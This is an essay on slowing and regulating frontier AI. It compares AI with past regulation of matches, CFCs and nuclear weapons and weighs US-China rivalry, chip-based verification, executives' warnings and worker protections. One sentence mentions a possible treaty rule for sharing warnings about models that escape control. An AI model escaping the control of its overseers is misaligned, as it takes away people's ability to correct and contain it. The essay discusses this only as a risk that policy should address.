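A country that slows its own AI companies may help another country's companies catch up. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the leading companies' ratings in March 2026 on a public leaderboard, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic had 1,503 points and the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424. This lead is narrow, since under the usual formula for such ratings people would prefer Anthropic's model about 61 per cent of the time. The votes do not measure skill at cyberattacks or AI research, where the gap may be larger.

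Match makers and CFC producers also complained that foreign competitors would benefit if their own country acted alone. Governments eventually dealt with both problems partly through treaties, and the largest CFC producer wanted one. A treaty on AI would be harder because governments expect military advantages from AI, which they did not expect from matches or CFCs.

Nuclear history is a more useful comparison. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. According to research cited by Hatz, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other.

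Amodei's proposal could face the same objection. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants global coordination, but also restrictions on chips for China and a slowdown that does not let China overtake the United States. Chinese leaders could reasonably see this as an attempt to keep them behind. They might still agree to narrower rules, such as sharing warnings about models that escape control, because those would protect China too.

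Verification would be another obstacle to a treaty. Inspectors cannot detect a copied model the way they can detect radioactive material. Some works that Hatz reviews suggest monitoring advanced chips instead, since only a few companies make them. This would help with large training runs but less with models already copied.

Rivalry with China is a good reason to design national rules carefully, rather than rely on company policies, because a company that slows down alone also risks falling behind China and has to worry about competitors at home. Many useful rules, such as protecting whistleblowers or reporting an attack within three days, would take little time to follow and would be unlikely to give China the lead.

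### Why rules on AI could come sooner

Earlier developers often denied that their products were dangerous. Match makers told investigators that phossy jaw had disappeared, and DuPont's chairman reportedly called the ozone theory rubbish. AI executives have been much more open about the dangers. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that a commercial "race to the bottom" could make the dangers worse, and *‘We must slow the pace’* in the Financial Express reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI supported the call to slow down.

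Legislators therefore need not spend years proving that a danger might exist. But admitting a danger is easier than reducing it, and METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed by the time Amodei asked for a slower pace. The executives also disagree about what should follow. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, and that President Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

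Public concern has also come unusually early. Cars had killed more than a million Americans before Congress passed a national safety law, but California, New York and the European Union regulated frontier models before any had caused a mass disaster. Concern can fade if nothing terrible happens, though, and voters may care more about jobs or electricity bills. Hatz describes a similar opportunity from about 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed giving up control of nuclear technology but reached no agreement.

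Skilled AI staff are still scarce, which gives them more influence than most workers had in the match factories or on the railways. Ghaffary reports that Coxon's resignation helped increase public anxiety about AI in the week that Amodei published his essay. Employees who want a protected right to warn regulators, or to refuse dangerous work, have good reason to seek it now. A law or union contract could still protect them once their employers need them less, as the 1969 Coal Act did for miners.
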